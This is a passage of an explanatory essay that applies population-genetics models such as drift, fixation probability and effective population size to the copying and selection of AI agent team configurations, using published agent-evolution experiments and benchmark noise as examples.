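Cao and colleagues also changed the base model after evolution, and most of the improvement remained. On GAIA, when the systems ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one that had evolved with GPT-5.6-Luna scored 76, one that had evolved with the DeepSeek model scored 80, and one that had never evolved scored 58. When they ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, the system that had evolved with the DeepSeek model scored 77, the one that had evolved with GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78, and the one that had never evolved scored 72.

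None of this is selection among teams yet, because no team has offspring. EvoTeam revises its teams in place and never copies them, and a new team starts with an empty set of rules. But its division between rules and skills helps us work out what would happen if someone copied the best teams.

### What selection among teams could change

A team's rules, roles and communication structure can respond to selection among teams when they belong to that team alone. Its roster can also respond, even if every agent on it also works on other teams, because teams can differ in which agents they use.

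Shared skills are harder for this kind of selection to improve. Suppose team 1 trains *x*. The training takes two points from team 1's score, but the improved *x* adds five points to the score of each of its teams. Team 1 gains three points overall and team 2 gains five. Both move ahead of teams that don't use *x*, so copying good teams may spread *x*. But if the two teams were equal before and engineers copy only the single best team, they will copy team 2, which did none of the training. Team 1 is like the vervet monkey that gives the alarm. If it had put the same effort into a private rule that added five points to its own score, it would be three points ahead of team 2.

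The rules of a team also resemble the patterns of interaction that Doolittle and Booth emphasized in the dispute over holobionts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggested that selection on holobionts preserves these patterns, whichever lineages of cells carry them out. For microbes, it can be hard to say how such a pattern passes from one generation to the next. In EvoTeam the pattern is partly a written text, so if someone copied a team, we could trace the text directly.

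It is better to stop treating the team as a unit when it has little of its own to pass on. If a program assembles a new team for every task and keeps only the agents' improvements, we should track the agents. If agents can also pass their skills to one another as text, we should track each skill, because an agent may disappear after its best skill has spread to fifty others. If the ranking of teams depends on how we divide a shared agent among its teams, it is not a sound basis for deciding which team to copy.

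Engineers can test whether a team matters by moving several agents of known ability between teams and giving all the teams the same tasks. If each agent contributes about as much wherever it works, selecting agents should be enough. If the same agents do much better under one team's rules, the engineers should copy that team's configuration. They should count its copies separately from copies of the agents, because a company could add ten teams in a month without making any new agents.

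## Are there enough competing teams for selection to outweigh chance?

When a company adds ten teams in a month by copying existing ones, luck may decide which ones it copies. Suppose the company has places for ten repair teams, all equally good. Every month the engineers fill each place with a copy of a team picked at random from the previous month, with repeats allowed. Each team has a 35% chance of leaving no copies in the first month (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). After roughly a year and a half, on average, all ten teams will descend from a single one of the originals. In the company's records, one design will have spread and nine will have died out, even though the surviving design was no better than the others.

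This is drift, and the engineers' procedure is the Wright-Fisher model, the standard idealised model of a population in genetics. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) apply it to ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Team configurations are more like these than like genes. They explain that a larger population drifts more slowly but reaches the same end state. With a thousand teams, a single line would still take over, but it would need about 2,000 months.

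### The chance that a better team takes over

Suppose that one team gains a new prompt, its copies inherit the prompt, and the engineers become slightly more likely to pick it. Let *s* be this advantage, so that *s* = 0.05 means they are 5% more likely to pick this team than any one of its rivals. If there are *N* teams and each copy has one parent, the chance that the new variant eventually fills every place is approximately

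(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

A variant that makes no difference has a chance of 1/*N*. For a harmful variant, *s* is negative.

| Number of teams | 5% advantage | No difference | 5% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

Any variant, better or worse, is more likely to take over a population of ten teams than one of a thousand. With ten teams, a 5% advantage makes a variant only one and a half times as likely to take over as one with no effect, compared with 95 times as likely with a thousand. If better and worse variants were equally common, worse ones would account for nearly 30% of their combined takeovers with ten teams and almost none with a thousand. As a rough guide, chance dominates when *N* × *s*, the number of teams times the advantage, is well below 1. For a 5% advantage, *N*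 × *s* reaches 1 at twenty teams.

Even a large population loses about nine in ten of its 5% improvements, because a variant that exists in one copy can easily go uncopied in its first few months. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* notes that in the classical model the chance of success almost never exceeds twice the variant's fitness advantage (2*s*), though it can in a growing population. A natural mutation starts in a single organism, but engineers can start a new variant in twenty of their thousand teams at once, which raises its chance of success from about 10% to 86%.

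We can't infer *s* directly from a team's test score. If engineers always copy the highest-scoring team, a team that is only slightly better could leave far more copies than its rivals, provided the tests can detect the difference.

### The effective number of collectives

Owners of real teams don't pick as evenly as the Wright-Fisher model assumes. The effective number of collectives is the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. If the number of teams stays constant, Deffner and colleagues' formula is

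effective number = (*N* − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring that teams leave. In the Wright-Fisher model the variance is about 1, so the effective number equals the actual number.

Suppose that a thousand configurations are equally good, but that chance makes some of them popular. Ten leave 91 copies each, 90 leave one copy each, and 900 leave none. The average is one copy, but the variance is about 82, so the effective number is 999/82, or about 12. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* gives a version of the takeover formula for such cases:

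(1 − e^(−2*sNₑ*/*N*)) / (1 − e^(−2*sNₑ*))

where *Nₑ* is the effective number. A new variant with a 5% advantage would have a 0.17% chance of taking over these thousand teams, compared with 9.5% if copying were as even as in the Wright-Fisher model. A variant with no advantage would have a 0.1% chance.

The effective number can also exceed the actual number. If owners copied every team exactly once, the variance would be zero and there would be no drift. In the paper's calculation for 1,000 individuals, a 10% advantage has an 18% chance of success when the effective number is also 1,000, 33% when it is 2,000, and 4% when it is 200.

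*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) gives examples with ten parents and 75 offspring. If five parents leave ten offspring each and five leave five each, the effective number is 10.1. If five leave fifteen each and the other five leave none, it is 5.3. If one leaves 50, another leaves 25 and eight leave none, it is 1.8. Waples is writing about animals, but Deffner and colleagues' formula for copied traits gives the same figures.

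Deffner and colleagues also show that if everyone copies from *R* randomly chosen models, the effective number is *R*, so a thousand teams that all come from five randomly chosen templates drift like five teams. They also show that a temporary drop in population size has lasting effects. If a population has 10 members for one generation and 1,000 for the next nine, its effective number over those ten generations is only about 92, because the small generation counts heavily in the average.

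Luck in test scores is another source of variation in copying. *Not Quite Lost in Translation* deals with a similar problem in cells, which sometimes misread their genes when making proteins, so that genetically identical cells differ in fitness. *Not Quite Lost in Translation* uses the formula

effective number = *N* / (1 + *e*²)

where *e* is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its average. Suppose that engineers have 100 equally good teams and copy each in proportion to its score, which averages 70 but varies by 6 points through luck. Then *e* is 6/70 and the effective number is 99, so the luck hardly matters. If the engineers instead made all their copies from the five top scorers, the effective number would be about 5. The rule for copying matters much more here than the noise in the scores.

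When a few teams are copied far more than the rest, a real advantage can barely improve a variant's chance of taking over. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) models populations in which a few individuals sometimes leave an enormous number of offspring. In its most skewed case, a new variant with advantage *s* takes over a population of *N* with a probability of roughly 1/*N*^(1−*s*). For a 5% advantage among a thousand teams, this is about 0.14%, compared with 0.1% for a variant with no advantage. A market in which one template occasionally becomes extremely popular might work like this.

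However, the variance in copying can come from merit as well as luck. If the ten popular configurations had been better, part of the variance would reflect selection, and an effective number of 12 would exaggerate the role of chance. One test is whether their copies are popular too.

### When evolution inside teams is faster

Selection among collectives can also fail because evolution inside them undoes its work. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2020), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, simulated 500,000 members that lived in collectives. Members inherited their degree of altruism, and a collective that grew beyond a maximum size split at random into two. When evolution among collectives and evolution within them exactly balanced,

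*n* × *m*^α = a constant

where *n* is the maximum number of members in a collective, *m* is the members' mutation rate, and α is an exponent that depends on the trait and on the strength of selection. Larger collectives or more frequent mutations tip the balance towards selfish members.

Takeuchi and colleagues derive the law from the amount of variation at each level. When selection is weak, the two levels balance if

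selection among collectives × variance among collectives = selection within collectives × variance within collectives

For a trait that varies by degrees, the variance within collectives grows in proportion to *n* × *m*. The variance among collectives doesn't depend on *n* if there are many collectives, and in one range of conditions it grows only as *m*^(2/3). In that range, the ratio of the first variance to the second grows as *n* × *m*^(1/3), so α is 1/3.

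The exponent determines how much the mutation rate must fall to keep the balance when collectives become larger.

| Case | α | Mutation rate needed if collectives become four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier simulations of protocells | about 1/2 | 1/16 of the old rate |
| Trait that varies by degrees, weak selection | 1/3 | 1/64 of the old rate |
| Trait that varies by degrees, extremely weak selection | near 0 | no realistic cut is enough |
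| Trait that is either present or absent, extremely weak selection | near 1 | 1/4 of the old rate |

In their equations, the number of collectives matters most when selection is so weak that drift produces nearly all the variation. The variance among *L* collectives is then *L* − 1 times the variance within them. If selection within collectives were ten times as strong as selection among them, the population would need more than eleven collectives for altruism to increase on average. When selection among collectives is stronger, the variance among them no longer depends on the size of the whole population, and adding collectives helps much less.

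*The success of artificial selection for collective composition* (Lee, Shou and Park, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about breeding groups of microbes. In its model, each group contains fast-growing and slow-growing cells, and a breeder wants a particular mixture. In every cycle, the breeder founds all the new groups from the one group closest to that mixture. With ten groups of 1,000 founding cells each, the breeder could not reach an even mixture because the fast cells multiplied too quickly inside every group. Starting each group with 700 cells or fewer made any mixture possible. Using more groups helped only slightly.

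The best of many groups improves slowly as the number of groups rises. If a trait follows a bell curve, the best of 10 groups is typically 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each of these tenfold increases adds one standard deviation or less. Lee and colleagues also found that copying only the best group worked better than copying the top 5%. They note that an earlier study found the opposite when luck affected the groups' traits, because copying more groups kept some good ones that had been unlucky. Engineers with noisy tests are in the same situation as that earlier study.

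These models matter for agent teams mainly if agents can copy themselves inside a team. If people copy whole configurations instead, the members can't outbreed one another and the scaling law doesn't apply. A team of three agents is very small by biological standards, which favours selection among teams, but its mutation rate could be very high if the agents rewrite their prompts after every task. Takeuchi and colleagues also assume that members never move between collectives, so their model doesn't cover agents shared between teams. They intend the model to describe only short-term evolution, and leave testing the scaling law in real organisms to future experiments.

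### A thousand teams on five configurations

Suppose that a thousand teams run on five configurations, with shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A common measure of diversity is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 1 / 0.415 = 2.4

The teams are as concentrated as if they were divided equally among 2.4 configurations. Many people would also call this diversity measure an effective number, but it describes how teams are distributed at one moment. The effective number that measures drift depends on how many offspring each team leaves.

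Either the drift number or the diversity number can be the larger one. If owners can edit and copy each of the thousand teams separately, and pick among them at random, the drift number is 1,000 and the diversity number is still 2.4. If a thousand teams have a thousand different configurations but owners make all the next teams from one of them, the diversity number is 1,000 and the drift number is 1. Deffner and colleagues found a less extreme version of the second case. When people in their model preferred to copy rare variants, diversity was higher than under random copying even though the drift number was lower. Exchanging a few people between two populations also raised diversity, without changing the drift number.

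Whether selection outweighs chance depends on how many of the thousand teams can succeed or fail separately. If each of the five configurations has a master file that updates all its copies, there are only five competitors. A variant with a 5% advantage then has a 24% chance of taking over, compared with 20% for a variant with no advantage. The six hundred copies of the leading configuration may give its owners an excellent estimate of how good it is, but they still count as one competitor.

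We should calculate the diversity number separately for configurations, base models and frameworks (the software that runs agents and passes messages between them). If ten thousand teams all had different configurations but used the same base model, the diversity number would be 10,000 for configurations and 1 for base models. Selection could still act on the configurations, but the provider could disrupt every team at once by withdrawing the model.

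### How many variants published systems compare

Researchers usually evolve very few agents at a time. The first two systems in the table select single agents, and the third selects team configurations.

| System | New variants in each step | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | 2 | 30 on one benchmark, 20 on another |
| Population-Centered Evolution | 2 | 10 |
| EvoMAS | 1 | a fixed number for each task |

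Weng and colleagues therefore produced at most 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Yan and colleagues produced up to 20 in a standard run. They ran both their own method and Group-Evolving Agents twice on SWE-bench Verified and three times on Polyglot. Hu and colleagues started EvoMAS with five published team designs for reasoning and office tasks, and seven for programming. Averaging their results over three trials of each task makes the reported scores more reliable, but within each trial the system still had to choose a winner from the judge's scores.

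Few of the agents left many offspring. In one of Yan and colleagues' runs of Group-Evolving Agents, an agent from the second round was a parent of 14 of the 16 later children. In a run of their own method, another early agent was a parent of all 16. Both agents ranked highly for performance and novelty, but features they had by chance could spread too.

According to the takeover formula, these populations are much too small to select a 5% advantage reliably. They improved anyway, partly because the advantages were much larger than 5%. In each run of Population-Centered Evolution on Polyglot, the largest gain of a child over its parent was between 17 and 19 of the 60 tasks. A language model designed the changes after studying earlier failures, so they were not random mutations. An archive that keeps every working agent also protects against one effect of drift, because a good agent passed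 over in one round can still become a parent later.

Luck can make separate runs differ widely at the start. Yan and colleagues began two runs of Group-Evolving Agents from the same agent. The first two children solved 41 and 31 of 60 tasks in one run, and 25 and 15 in the other. By the end, the best agents of the two runs solved 43 and 41, so the slow start did little lasting harm. Two runs are too few to show how often a bad start would do more harm.

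### How much of a ranking is luck

A score based on 60 tasks is a fairly rough measure. If a team can solve 70% of some large class of tasks, its score on 60 of them chosen at random has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. For the difference between two teams tested on separate sets of 60 tasks, it is about 8 points. A team that can solve 73% of tasks would then beat one that can solve 70% only about 64% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 tasks. Weng and colleagues used only ten tasks to guide evolution on Polyglot, which gives a standard error of about 14 points at the same success rate.

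Giving every team the same tasks removes some of this luck. A team that always solves the same 42 of the 60 tasks and fails the other 18 will score 70% every time. The 6 points still describe how far that score might be from the team's success rate on other tasks, but they overstate how much the score would change if the team repeated the test. When Yan and colleagues ran their final agents five times on the same 60 tasks, the standard deviations of their scores were between 2.2 and 4.3 points.

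Chance can inflate the winning agent's score. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent that Yan and colleagues selected from their own method scored 75.0% during evolution but averaged 70.3% when they retested it on the same tasks. The best agent from Group-Evolving Agents fell from 71.7% to 66.3%. If twenty equally good agents each took one test, and luck varied their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would typically be about 5.5 points above the winner's true average, so drops of about 5 points are unsurprising. The pattern was weaker on Polyglot, where one winner fell from 100% to 96.0% and the other rose from 90.0% to 92.0%.

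Both SWE-bench winners still did much better than the agent they descended from, which averaged 56.7% in the repeated tests. The tests could detect an improvement of 10 points or more, but were less suited to choosing among good agents a point or two apart.

Wang and colleagues' repeated tests of 16 evolved agents, with 89 or 97 tasks per pass, allow a similar comparison. Evolution changed the agents' average success rates by between −2.2 and +6.6 points, while an agent's score varied from one pass to the next with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.8 points. With a typical standard deviation of 3.3 points, the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Only four of the 16 changes were larger than that. Someone who tested each agent once before and once after evolution would often have been wrong about whether it had improved. These were single agents,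 and teams' scores could vary more or less.

### Teams in everyday use

We can't tell from these experiments whether selection outweighs chance among the teams that companies and individuals actually use. None of the studies above reports how many agent teams are deployed, what share of them use each base model or framework, or how often owners copy and retire them. The number of users or running agents would be a poor substitute for the number of teams, because a single configuration can serve millions of people and start thousands of runs.

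A company could calculate both effective numbers for its own teams from fairly simple records: a list of the configurations that people can edit separately, the parent of each one, and the dates on which people copied or retired it. The current shares of the configurations would give the diversity number, and the number of offspring each left in a year would give the drift number. Calculating either number for all deployed teams would require combining such records from many companies and recognising when different companies' teams came from the same public template. Without that last step, a thousand companies using one template would look like a thousand independent lineages.
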